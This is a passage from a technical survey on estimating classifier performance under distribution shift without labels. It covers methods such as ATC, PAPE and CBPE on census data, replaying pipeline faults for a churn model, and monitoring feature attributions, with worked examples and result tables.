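| Target data | ATC | MaNo | COT | Nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 0.761 | 0.889 | 0.956 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet, ordinary corruptions | 0.859 | 0.814 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet, corruptions based on 3D scenes | 0.985 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.975 |
| Average over the four | 0.877 | 0.882 | 0.971 | 0.984 |

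ATC had some very weak results that its averages don't show. Its $R^2$ was 0.977 for a DenseNet on ordinary ImageNet corruptions but only 0.409 for ConvNeXt, a newer design. It was also unreliable for choosing between models. Its ranking of candidate models correlated with the true ranking at 0.994 on ImageNetV2 but at 0.111 on Camelyon17, where the nuclear norm reached 0.772.

Scores that reward an even spread of predictions work less well when some labels are much rarer than others. When Deng and colleagues made the rarest label less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one, the nuclear norm and COT became less reliable, but average confidence and the difference of confidences did not. This is a serious limitation in fraud detection or medical screening, where one label may be a hundred times as common as the other. Like the distances between datasets, the nuclear norm also cannot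 be converted into an accuracy without labelled shifted data.

### Confidence thresholds in language models

Several papers from 2026 test the related question of whether a language model confidence score or threshold developed on one set of questions still works on another. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the model answered 81% of questions correctly on familiar datasets and 65% on six new ones, and answers above the same threshold were less accurate on the new datasets. ATC would predict the accuracy on the new datasets correctly only if a threshold with 19% of the familiar answers below it had 35% of the new answers below it.

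*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies score thresholds that a model must pass before it answers, designed to keep its error rate under a set limit. For Qwen and Gemma models, thresholds from one multiple-choice test were so strict that the models answered no questions on another. The same happened between two collections of open questions, NQ Open and TriviaQA. The paper attributes this second failure to differences between the collections, but that cannot be the only cause, because the models also answered nothing when the threshold came from labelled TriviaQA questions alone.

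The choice of score matters too. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compares estimators trained on labelled questions with the average log-probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer. The log-probability did at least as well on familiar questions and much better on new kinds of question, because the trained estimators had learned which familiar topics were easy. But *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that these probabilities had a calibration error of 14 points, against 8 for a method based on agreement between answers, when the language of the questions changed. The relation between the probabilities and agreement also seemed to vary between datasets.

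## Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation on census data

Most of the methods tested on images estimate only accuracy, which can be a poor guide when one label is rare. If 1% of card payments are fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is 99% accurate but catches no fraud. A bank would rather know the model's precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) and its recall (the share of fraudulent payments that it flags). In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) proposed Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE), which estimates these metrics as well as accuracy. They designed it for binary classifiers on tabular data under covariate shift.

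### The expected confusion matrix

PAPE extends an earlier method, Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE), from Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*. CBPE starts from the model's scores, where a score $s_i$ is the estimated probability that case $i$ has label 1. If the scores are calibrated, a case with a score of 0.9 and a positive prediction has a 90% chance of being a true positive and a 10% chance of being a false positive. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of cases in each cell of the confusion matrix:

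$$\widehat{TP}=\sum_{\hat y_i=1}s_i,\qquad \widehat{FP}=\sum_{\hat y_i=1}(1-s_i),\qquad \widehat{FN}=\sum_{\hat y_i=0}s_i,\qquad \widehat{TN}=\sum_{\hat y_i=0}(1-s_i).$$

Suppose four cases have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model predicts 1 for any score of at least 0.5. The first three predictions are positive, so the expected number of true positives is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3, and the expected number of false positives is 0.7. The fourth prediction is negative, so it adds an expected 0.3 false negatives and 0.7 true negatives. The expected accuracy is (2.3 + 0.7)/4 = 75%.

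The same four numbers also give a precision of 2.3/3, about 77%, and a recall of roughly 2.3/2.6, about 88%. The recall figure is approximate because dividing two averages doesn't generally give the average of their ratio. The exact expected recall for these four cases is 90%, but the difference becomes negligible in a batch of thousands.

CBPE can also give a probability distribution for each metric, because it treats each prediction as independently right or wrong with a known probability. All four predictions are right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 30%, and exactly three are right with probability 44%. In a batch with 500 cases at each of the four scores, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 73.2% to 76.8%. The interval accounts only for random variation in the labels, so it is valid only if the scores are calibrated on the target data.

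### Why calibration fails under covariate shift

A model can give the same score to very different people. Suppose a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 and ignores whether that person is self-employed. In the source data, 80% of the people at each score are employees and 20% are self-employed. In the target data, 40% are employees and 60% are self-employed. The table gives the share of people who earn more than $50,000.

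| Score | Employees | Self-employed | Everyone, source | Everyone, target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 95% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 10% | 30% | 20% |

This is covariate shift, because the probability of a high income at a given score has not changed among employees or among self-employed people. The model is perfectly calibrated on the source, but on the target every score is 10 points too high.

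*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) describes covariate shift as "fragile" because it can hold for the full set of inputs but fail for a simplified version of them. A score is an extreme simplification, since it reduces all of a person's features to one number.

### Recalibrating with density ratios

PAPE estimates how common each kind of source case is in the target, then recalibrates the scores on the reweighted source data. It repeats the following steps for each new batch of target data.

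1. Combine the labelled source cases with the unlabelled target cases and train a classifier to tell them apart. Let $h(x)$ be its estimated probability that a case with input $x$ comes from the target.

2. Convert this probability into a density ratio, the weight that importance weighting uses. With $n_s$ source cases and $n_t$ target cases, the odds $h/(1-h)$ estimate $n_t\,p_t(x)/\bigl(n_s\,p_s(x)\bigr)$, so
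$$\hat w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

3. Fit a regression that predicts the true label from the model's score, using the source cases with these weights. Call the result $c(s)$.

4. Replace each target score $s$ with $c(s)$ and calculate the expected confusion matrix again.

If the example has 1,000 source people and 500 target people, 800 of the source people and 200 of the target people are employees, so a good classifier gives an employee $h=0.2$. The odds are 0.25 and the weight is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The source has 200 self-employed people and the target has 300, so for them $h=0.6$, the odds are 1.5 and the weight is 3.

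Of 100 source people who received a score of 0.6, 80 are employees, including 52 high earners, and 20 are self-employed, including 8 high earners. Weighting each employee by 0.5 and each self-employed person by 3 gives 0.5 × 52 + 3 × 8 = 50 high earners out of a total of 0.5 × 80 + 3 × 20 = 100, so the recalibrated score is $c(0.6)=0.5$. In the same way, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2.

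| Estimate for the four cases | CBPE | PAPE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True positives | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| False positives | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| False negatives | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| True negatives | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 70% |
| Precision | 77% | 67% |
| Recall | 88% | 91% |

The new scores serve only to estimate performance, so the model's predictions stay the same, including the positive one for the person whose score has fallen to 0.5. The regression can therefore have any shape, whereas ordinary recalibration methods usually have to keep the cases in the same order. Białek and colleagues used LightGBM, a fast implementation of gradient-boosted trees, for both the classifier and the regression.

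They also proved that the error in estimated accuracy is at most the average calibration error that remains on the target. In this example, CBPE's average calibration error is 10 points, but its accuracy estimate is off by only 5. Its scores overestimate the chance that the three positive predictions are correct and underestimate it for the negative one, so the errors partly cancel. Precision involves only the positive predictions, whose errors all go in the same direction, so that estimate is off by the full 10 points. Białek and colleagues list precision among the metrics that the bound covers, but for precision the calibration error has to be averaged over the positive predictions alone. The bound does not cover F1, which combines precision and recall.

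Inaccurate weights leave part of the calibration error in place. If the classifier underestimated the shift and gave weights of 0.75 to employees and 2 to the self-employed, each score would fall by 5 points instead of 10, and the estimated accuracy would be 72.5%.

A developer could instead try to calibrate the original model within many groups at once, which is called multicalibration. The model would then stay calibrated under any shift that can be described using those groups. But the developer would have to anticipate those shifts, and the procedure might change the model's predictions. PAPE avoids both problems because it fits one correction to the target data after they arrive and leaves the model's predictions alone.

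### The census experiments

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks based on US census surveys. The five tasks they used concern income, public health insurance, moving house, employment and travel time to work. With data from all 50 states for 2015 to 2018, these tasks gave 250 datasets.

For each dataset, Białek and colleagues trained five types of model on the 2015 data: logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and two kinds of gradient-boosted trees. The labelled 2016 data was the source data for the estimation methods. They divided the 2017 and 2018 data into batches of 2,000 people, estimated the model's performance on each batch without labels, and then used the labels to check the estimate. The shifts are therefore real changes within a state from 2016 to the next two years. They dropped combinations of dataset and model that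 had fewer than 6,000 people in the 2016 data or where the model ranked people worse than chance, which left 959 combinations and 36,557 batches.

An error of one percentage point matters more for a model whose accuracy normally varies little. They therefore divided each error by the standard error, which they found by drawing 500 random samples of 2,000 people from the 2016 data and measuring how much the model's performance varied between them. For a model with 80% accuracy, one standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. Even if nothing had changed since 2016, assuming the 2016 accuracy would give an average error of about 0.8 standard errors, because each batch is a finite sample.

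The table shows the average absolute error in these units and, in brackets, the root mean square error, which penalises large errors more heavily. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. PAPE and CBPE estimate AUROC by calculating the expected confusion matrix at every possible cut-off. "Reverse testing" trains a second model on the target data, using the first model's predictions as labels, and checks the second model against the source labels.

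| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 (2.88) | 2.53 (8.23) | 1.45 (2.30) |
| Reverse testing | 2.31 (5.41) | 2.06 (4.74) | 1.85 (4.29) |
| Confidence Optimal Transport | 2.10 (4.31) | not tested | not tested |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 1.58 (2.79) | 2.97 (9.06) | 1.90 (3.52) |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 (1.80) | 2.56 (8.52) | 1.37 (2.75) |
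| CBPE | 1.08 (1.75) | 1.03 (2.12) | 1.07 (1.68) |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 (1.40) | 1.07 (1.74) | 1.06 (1.56) |
| PAPE | 0.97 (1.28) | 0.90 (1.34) | 0.99 (1.45) |

PAPE has the smallest error in every column, but on a typical batch it is only slightly more accurate than CBPE and importance weighting. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between 0.97 and 1.08 is about 0.1 percentage points. The root mean square errors differ more, so the weights probably help mainly by preventing some of CBPE's large errors. When Białek and colleagues sorted the batches by how much performance had actually changed, PAPE's advantage was clearest for the largest changes. For changes of less than two standard errors, assuming no change was accurate enough.

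Average Thresholded Confidence did very well on ImageNet, but here it is barely better than assuming no change when estimating accuracy, and worse than assuming no change for F1 and AUROC. The comparison is fair for accuracy but not for F1 and AUROC, which the method was not designed to estimate. Białek and colleagues adapted it by choosing a threshold so that the share of source cases above it equalled the source F1 or AUROC, and there is no obvious reason why that share should follow F1 on new data. The result for Confidence Optimal Transport is less surprising, because that method assumes that label proportions stay the same.

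Białek and colleagues report that PAPE's lead over the next-best method is statistically significant, with a p-value that rounds to zero. The test overstates the evidence because up to five models were scored on the same people, and batches from the same state are similar. The researchers also chose LightGBM for the recalibration after trying several alternatives. If they compared the alternatives on these batches, PAPE and CBPE had a small advantage over importance weighting, which has no recalibration step. The comparison between PAPE and CBPE is more reliable because both use the same kind of regression.

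### Batch size

Smaller batches make every estimate less accurate. Białek and colleagues tested sizes from 100 to 5,000 people, but only for one model (LightGBM predicting employment in California) and one metric (AUROC), because the experiment required a lot of computation. Importance weighting lost the most accuracy with small batches.

Part of the reason may be that the methods fall back on different estimates when the weights are poor. Suppose the classifier has too few target cases to learn anything, so every weight is 1. Importance weighting then returns the source accuracy, which is the same as assuming no change. PAPE returns CBPE's estimate, which still takes the target scores into account. In the census results, the accuracy error is 1.62 for the source accuracy and 1.08 for CBPE.

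Another reason, according to Białek and colleagues, is that PAPE averages probabilities, while importance weighting averages predictions that are either right or wrong. In the four-case example without any shift, the probabilities of being right are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, and their variance is 0.0125. The variance of the right-or-wrong outcomes is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, fifteen times as large. But this calculation assumes that the recalibration is known exactly. PAPE learns it from the same labelled source cases that importance weighting uses, so its real advantage is smaller. The more general formula that Białek and colleagues give for a shifted target is also unreliable, because it applies the weights to target cases instead of source cases.

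### When the assumptions fail

Like other label-free methods, PAPE cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because all its weights are then 1. A concept shift can arise because a relevant feature is missing from the data. If nobody had recorded who was self-employed, and no other feature revealed it, the shift in the income example would be a concept shift in the recorded features. PAPE would then estimate an accuracy of 75% when the true figure is 70%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022), which used CBPE to estimate how well a model identifies quasars, also warns that its estimates may be less accurate under concept shift.

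Label shift causes a similar problem. In the flu clinic, 47% of feverish patients had flu in the source data and 77% had it in winter. Fever is the only input, so reweighting patients by whether they have a fever cannot change the proportion of feverish patients who have flu. If a model predicts flu for every feverish patient, PAPE would still estimate its precision at 47% in winter.

The census experiments do not show how much harm such shifts do, because Białek and colleagues did not separate covariate shift from other changes. They came closer to measuring this harm in a second experiment with eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark that divides its data into familiar and shifted domains, where the shifts need not be covariate shifts. PAPE again had the smallest errors, but its error in estimating accuracy rose to 1.52 standard errors. The error was 1.59 for importance weighting, 1.79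 for CBPE and 2.11 for assuming no change. The labelled data for fitting the estimators included cases from the shifted domains, which a monitoring team would not normally have, so errors on a completely new domain could be larger.

Target inputs outside the source range have no defined weight, since $p_s(x)$ is zero. PAPE still produces an estimate for them by treating them like source cases with the same score, and its confidence interval does not reveal the problem. A team can look for target cases that the source-versus-target classifier identifies with near certainty, which may indicate missing overlap. Białek and colleagues mention this limitation but do not measure its effect.

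Density ratios also become harder to estimate as the number of features grows. With too little data, the classifier may fit chance differences between source and target and give a few source cases very large weights. Białek and colleagues therefore recommend PAPE mainly for data with few features. They required at least 6,000 labelled source cases, so the census results do not cover small datasets.

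### Independent comparisons

Three of the four authors worked at NannyML, a Belgian company that sells monitoring software, and the fourth, Kivimäki, is at the University of Helsinki. Kuberski is one of NannyML's founders, according to the news site Silicon Canals. Soda, which makes software for checking data quality, acquired the company in June 2025, according to element61's *Wrapping up the Soda launch week*. So the authors had a commercial interest in the result. Independent researchers seem to have tested only CBPE so far.

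Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) tested CBPE in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*. They trained models on each of three public chest X-ray collections to detect three conditions, then estimated each model's performance on all three collections. CBPE estimated balanced accuracy, specificity and AUROC about as well as it estimated accuracy. It did considerably worse on recall and failed badly on precision and F1. Versions of Average Thresholded Confidence and difference of confidences that estimate the whole confusion matrix did better overall.

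This is weaker evidence against CBPE than it appears, because Flühmann and colleagues used the models' scores without recalibrating them. They had found no clear benefit from temperature scaling, whether with one constant or one per class. CBPE's guarantees require calibrated scores, and the measured calibration errors were large, which fits the poor results for precision and F1. Białek and colleagues used a much more flexible regression, which might have corrected more of the error.

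When Flühmann and colleagues changed the share of patients with fluid around the lungs from 38% to values between 5% and 95%, none of the methods estimated performance reliably. CBPE was accurate only where the model happened to be well calibrated. PAPE might not do much better, since changing the share of ill patients is a label shift.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, criticise methods that recalibrate all classes in the same way, and cite earlier work by Kivimäki and colleagues as an example. Networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, so a single correction can be right on average but wrong for both groups. Their tool, MOVAL, fits separate parameters for each class. The criticism applies less to PAPE with two classes, because its regression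 can raise low scores and reduce high ones by different amounts. It would matter more if someone extended PAPE to many classes with a single correction for all of them.

The ranking of these methods may also depend on the data more than the census table suggests. In an earlier comparison on synthetic covariate shifts, *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that plain average confidence often beat more complex estimators, but the best choice varied greatly from case to case.

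## A churn model with a failed table join

The estimators described so far assume that recorded inputs are correct, so they treat a customer whose record shows no activity as inactive. But a fault that affects many records at once can shift the data just as a real change in customers would. Leest and colleagues study this problem using public data from KKBOX, a music streaming service. Seven days before a subscription expires, their model predicts whether the user will fail to renew within 30 days of expiry, so each label arrives 37 days after the prediction. The model's inputs include how much the user has listened recently.

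A fall in recorded activity may mean that users are listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. It may also mean that the table join, which attaches listening counts to user records, failed to match some users and filled the gaps with zeros. The unmatched users listen as much as before and are no more likely to leave. The model may need retraining if behaviour has changed, but a failed join needs to be fixed.

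Pipeline faults are common. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 37 practitioners. Data integrity problems were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven sessions. One team took a few months to notice that a filter had excluded a quarter of its data. Practitioners could easily detect a shift but struggled to tell a technical failure from a harmless change. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) worried less about slow, expected drift than about missing or corrupted data, which several had seen cause sharp drops in performance.

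### What users do and what the pipeline records

Leest and colleagues separate the population, which generates the true features $x$ and labels $y$, from the pipeline, which turns $x$ into the recorded features $x^*$. Either can change without the other. A change in listening habits alters $p(x,y)$, while a failed join alters $p(x^*\mid x)$.

The model only receives $x^*$. If the recording process depends on a user's features but not directly on the label, then

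$$p(y\mid x^*)=\sum_x p(y\mid x)\,p(x\mid x^*).$$

A pipeline fault changes $p(x\mid x^*)$, the distribution of actual features among users with a given record. It can therefore change $p(y\mid x^*)$, which looks like concept shift in the recorded data, even though $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed.

Suppose 20% of users are inactive and half of them leave, compared with 5% of active users. The model predicts that everyone with no recorded activity will leave. The table compares three possible changes. The F1 score is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$, where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives.

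| | Source | Less listening | Failed join | Some of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users who are really inactive | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Joins that fail, at random | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| Users recorded as inactive | 20% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Share of those who leave | 50% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Share of all users who leave | 14% | 32% | 14% | 23% |
| F1 of the model | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

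All three changes produce the same recorded activity, so unlabelled data again do not determine performance. After the failed join, only a third of the users recorded as inactive are actually inactive. The share of users in this recorded group who leave is therefore 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 5% = 20%, although no user's behaviour has changed.

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives a real example from healthcare. A regional provider's records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, while national data showed that at least 75.7% of adults in the region had received a dose. Many of the patients not listed as vaccinated had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in the patients.

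Zhou and colleagues show that a flag for each missing value makes the problem much easier. If values go missing at random, or depending only on features that are always recorded, the probability of each label given the recorded features and the flags stays the same, so the shift is a covariate shift. In the example, half of the users with a successful join and no activity still leave, as do 14% of the users whose join failed. Without the flags, the shift is generally neither a covariate shift nor a label shift. However, importance weighting cannot use the flag if no joins failed in the source data, because there are no flagged cases to reweight.

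### Optimal transport

Importance weighting assumes that users with the same recorded features are as likely to leave as before. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that each case keeps its label when its recorded features change.

The method pairs target cases with labelled source cases using optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the weight linking source case $i$ to target case $j$. Each of the $n_s$ source cases has a total weight of $1/n_s$, and each of the $n_t$ target cases has $1/n_t$. The algorithm chooses the weights that minimise

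$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\lVert x^s_i-x^t_j\rVert^2 .$$

The method then assigns each target case the label of the source case it is most strongly linked to and scores the model's predictions against these labels.

Suppose the example has 100 source users and 100 target users. Of the 60 target users recorded as inactive, 20 pair with the inactive source users. The other 40 pair with active source users because no inactive ones are left. On average, the borrowed labels mark 10 of the 20 and 2 of the 40 as leaving. That is 12 of 60, or 20%, which gives an estimated F1 of 0.32. This estimate is correct if the join failed, but much too low if users are listening less. Importance weighting keeps the old 50% rate for inactive users and estimates an F1 of 0.65, which is correct if users are listening less but much too high if the join failed.

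Optimal transport cannot track a rise in the overall churn rate. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* that when the source and target samples are the same size, the method matches cases one to one. Each source label is then used exactly once, so the estimated churn rate stays at 14% even if the true rate has risen to 32%.

Decker and colleagues had in mind faults such as dirt on a camera lens, which change the picture but not the object. They call a shift $\varepsilon$-approximately label-preserving if some transformation $T$ turns the source inputs into the target inputs and changes the probability of any set of labels by at most $\varepsilon$. For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that the estimate is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true value. This guarantee applies to labels carried over by $T$ itself, but the algorithm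 has to approximate $T$ from distances between cases. In their tests with simulated camera faults, more than 85% of the borrowed labels were correct, so accuracy estimates based on them would be off by less than 15 points.

They also use Shapley values to divide the estimated change in performance among the features, which could help locate a fault. They tested this on four tabular datasets, with two models each, by removing a quarter of the values in one column. The correlation between that column's score and the actual change in loss was between 0.03 and 0.12 in seven of the eight tests, and 0.43 in the other. This was better than two simpler attribution methods, but too weak to guide repairs.

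### Errors when the assumed cause is wrong

Leest and colleagues tested both estimators on the streaming data with a LightGBM model. They simulated a change in behaviour by including more low-activity users, and a failed join by setting activity to zero for a random half of the users. The table gives the average absolute error in the estimated F1 over 30 random draws.

| Change | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
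| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator works well for the change it assumes, but for the other change it does worse than assuming that nothing has changed. A monitoring team that sees only a fall in recorded activity therefore has no good basis for choosing between them. If the team had to pick one method without knowing the cause, assuming no change would be safest here, with a largest error of 0.12, compared with 0.16 for importance weighting and 0.41 for optimal transport. The order could be different with stronger or weaker simulated changes.

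Assuming no change also does best when both changes happen together, but this may be luck. In the worked example, less listening raises the F1 and a failed join lowers it. If the same happened in the experiment, the two effects partly cancelled out.

### Replaying the faults on labelled data

Leest and colleagues propose a four-step remedy, which is to find out what the pipeline did and then do the same to labelled source data.

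1. Instrument the pipeline, so that it records how it produced each feature. For a join, this is a flag that says whether the join succeeded. A statistical test then compares the failure rates in the source and target data.

2. Replay each detected fault on the source data. If a third of the joins now fail, choose a third of the source users at random, delete their listening counts and let the pipeline's usual rule fill in zeros. The labels stay the same.

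3. Reweight the source users to match the current population, using only data that the fault has not affected. These can be features from other tables, or the listening counts of users whose join succeeded.

4. Run the model on the altered source data and score it against the known labels, using the weights. This estimates current performance. Then repeat the test with one fault left out. The difference between the two results is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

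Write $V(G,M)$ for the model's performance with population $G$ and pipeline $M$. The gain from repairing fault $j$ is

$$\tau_j=V\bigl(G_t,\,M_t[j\leftarrow s]\bigr)-V(G_t,M_t),$$

where $[j\leftarrow s]$ means that operation $j$ works as it did in the source data and everything else stays as it is in the target.

In the last column of the worked example, 40% of users with a successful join are inactive, up from 20% in the source data. Inactive source users therefore get a weight of 2 and active ones a weight of 0.75. After replaying the failed joins, the estimated F1 is 0.51, which is correct. Without the fault it would be 0.63, so repairing the join would gain about 0.13. Without reweighting, the same test would estimate a gain of 0.21, because the source data has more active users that the fault can misrecord.

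Leest and colleagues describe how to replay six kinds of fault.

| Fault | What the pipeline records | How to replay it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing field | Whether the field was empty | Empty it at the current rate and fill it in as usual |
| Failed join | Whether the join succeeded | Empty all fields from the joined table together |
| Stale snapshot | The age of the stored values | Use stored values that were equally old at the time |
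| Delayed events | How far processing lags behind | Drop the most recent events and recalculate |
| Changed conversion | The original input as well as the feature | Draw from the values that the same input now produces |
| Partial software update | Which version handled each case | Assign versions at their current rates and convert accordingly |

Zhou and colleagues had earlier proposed a replay that needs no flags. It uses the fall in the share of non-zero values to estimate how many values to delete. In the worked example, this share falls from 80% to 40%, so the method would delete half of the recorded activity. That is correct for the failed join but not for a change in behaviour, because the method assumes that the population has stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues also used the method to adapt models that predict deaths in intensive care, so that a model from one hospital could be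 used at another. In both directions, the adapted models ranked patients less accurately than the unadapted ones. They suggest that the two hospitals' patients probably differed in other ways too.

### Results across datasets

Leest and colleagues tested their method on the streaming data, the twelve public TableShift datasets, and data on loan defaults and New York taxi trip durations. They kept the differences between populations already in these datasets and added simulated faults. The models whose performance they estimated were linear models, LightGBM and neural networks. The table shows the average error in estimated F1, multiplied by 100. It omits the taxi data, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

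| Data and fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Replay and reweight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TableShift, missing values | 4.81 | 3.99 | 12.22 | 2.63 |
| TableShift, changed conversions | 4.53 | 3.71 | 12.28 | 2.70 |
| Streaming, missing values | 11.21 | 9.87 | 15.71 | 6.84 |
| Streaming, stale snapshots | 11.37 | 16.96 | 16.22 | 8.46 |
| Streaming, changed conversions | 11.30 | 10.18 | 16.74 | 7.56 |
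| Loans, missing values | 2.90 | 3.45 | 4.22 | 3.39 |
| Loans, changed conversions | 3.33 | 3.48 | 4.64 | 3.41 |

When estimating F1, the combined method has the smallest error on TableShift and the streaming data, but on the loan data it does slightly worse than assuming no change. When estimating accuracy, it is also the best of the four methods on the loan data. With missing values in the streaming data, combining replay and reweighting gives an error of 6.84, compared with 10.23 for replay alone and 9.51 for reweighting alone. An error of about 7 points could still hide a serious decline.

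Reweighting also made estimates of the gain from a repair more accurate for every combination of dataset, fault and performance measure. With missing values in the streaming data, the error in the estimated F1 gain fell from 2.36 to 1.55 points. The actual gains averaged 3.25 points in size, so the remaining error was still almost half as large.

A team rarely has flags for every operation in its pipeline, so the researchers introduced four faults at once and let the method detect only some of them. The average error fell with each additional fault detected. Detecting one fault was enough to estimate current performance better than importance weighting did on every dataset and measure. Estimates of repair gains were better than assuming no gain, even when the method detected only the fault being repaired. Flagging only some operations is therefore still useful, at least when the flags are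 correct. The experiment did not include false alarms or faults attributed to the wrong operation.

### Twelve weeks of simulated monitoring

To illustrate how a team might use these estimates, Leest and colleagues followed the streaming model for twelve weeks and added five faults along the way. In week 6, the join that supplies user profiles failed for a large share of users, but repairing it would have gained little. An error in how the pipeline classified payment methods mattered more. In week 9, correcting the currency units was by far the most valuable repair. The full method identified this but underestimated the gain, while replay without reweighting predicted that the repair would do slight harm. In week 12, restoring an out-of-date activity snapshot would have lowered the F1 because the loss in recall would have outweighed the gain in precision.

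The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop was present in the original data, before any faults were added, and coincided with a near doubling of the churn rate from the week before. Leest and colleagues do not establish its cause. Their reweighting assumes that among users who are alike in the unaffected features, the other features and the labels are distributed as before. A concept shift in the population breaks this assumption, as does any other change that the unaffected features do not reflect. On TableShift, adding the target labels to the reweighting reduced the error in estimated F1 gains, especially when the populations were further apart, which suggests that the features alone did not capture some relevant changes.

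The added faults were also easier to handle than many real ones. Missing values and failed joins affected users at random, so the unaffected users were still representative of all users. If a join failed mainly for new accounts, the users with successful joins would be a biased sample, and replaying the failures at random would assign them to the wrong users. The test pipelines also had few steps between the original data and the features, while a fault in a real company may pass through many tables before it reaches the model. The study is a preprint and did not test the method on a real incident.

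## A Google recommendation model in 2019 and the cloud services for attribution monitoring

Feature attributions can help a team notice a pipeline fault, because a feature that stops reaching the model for many cases also contributes less to the predictions. *Monitoring feature attributions* (Taly and Sato, 2021) describes such an incident at Google.

In October 2019, Claudiu Gruia, a software engineer who worked on models that recommend content to billions of people daily, received an alert. One feature, which Taly and Sato call F1, had suddenly become less important to a model's predictions, and the model's accuracy had dropped sharply. A separate team produced F1, and an infrastructure migration had greatly reduced its coverage, the share of cases for which it had a value. Gruia quickly retrained the model. Two other features, F4 and F6, then became more important and made up for F1, and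 the model's quality recovered.

This is Google's own account, from a post announcing similar monitoring for its cloud customers. It gives no figures for the drop in accuracy or the recovery, and no indication of how often the same system had raised false alarms.

Labels probably arrived fairly soon in this case. The model most likely needed labelled cases from after the migration to learn to predict without F1, so Google must have had some soon afterwards. That is plausible for a recommendation model if the label is whether a user clicked. Google could then have measured the fall in accuracy directly, though perhaps a little later than the alert.

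Simply counting the missing values might also have worked, but the attributions indicate whether those values matter to the model.

### Average absolute attribution

Google's method starts with an attribution, such as a Shapley value, for each feature in each prediction. For feature $j$, it takes the average size of the attributions over $n$ cases, ignoring their signs:

$$A_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j(x_i)\bigr|.$$

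The service raises an alert when $A_j$ changes by more than a threshold the customer sets for that feature. Suppose F1 moves the model's score up or down by 0.2 when it has a value and contributes nothing when it is missing. If its coverage falls from 90% to 30%, its average absolute attribution falls from 0.18 to 0.06. Without the absolute value, the positive and negative contributions could cancel and hide the change.

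Customers can compare current attributions with those in the training data or from an earlier period of live use. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* calls a difference from the training data "skew" and a change over time "drift". Comparing with an earlier period requires no training data, but it could miss a slow decline that stays below the threshold at every comparison and becomes large over a year.

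A classifier with several labels has a separate score, and so a separate set of attributions, for each label. Taly and Sato recommend explaining the score of the predicted label. If only one label, such as "fraud", matters to the business, they consider it reasonable to always explain that label's score.

They give several reasons for monitoring attributions as well as the features themselves. One is that attributions are all in units of the model's score, whereas an age, a country and an embedding (a long list of numbers that represents a text or an image) require different distribution distances. Attributions can also be added, so an engineer working on a house-price model can combine those of city and school district into a single figure for location.

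Another reason is that attributions are linked to the prediction. The order number in the earlier supplier example would not trigger an alarm, because its attribution is always zero. A large change in an attribution usually means that the predictions have changed too. Taly and Sato mention an exception, in which the changes cancel out. If one feature's contribution rises by 0.1 in every case and another's falls by 0.1, the predictions stay the same.

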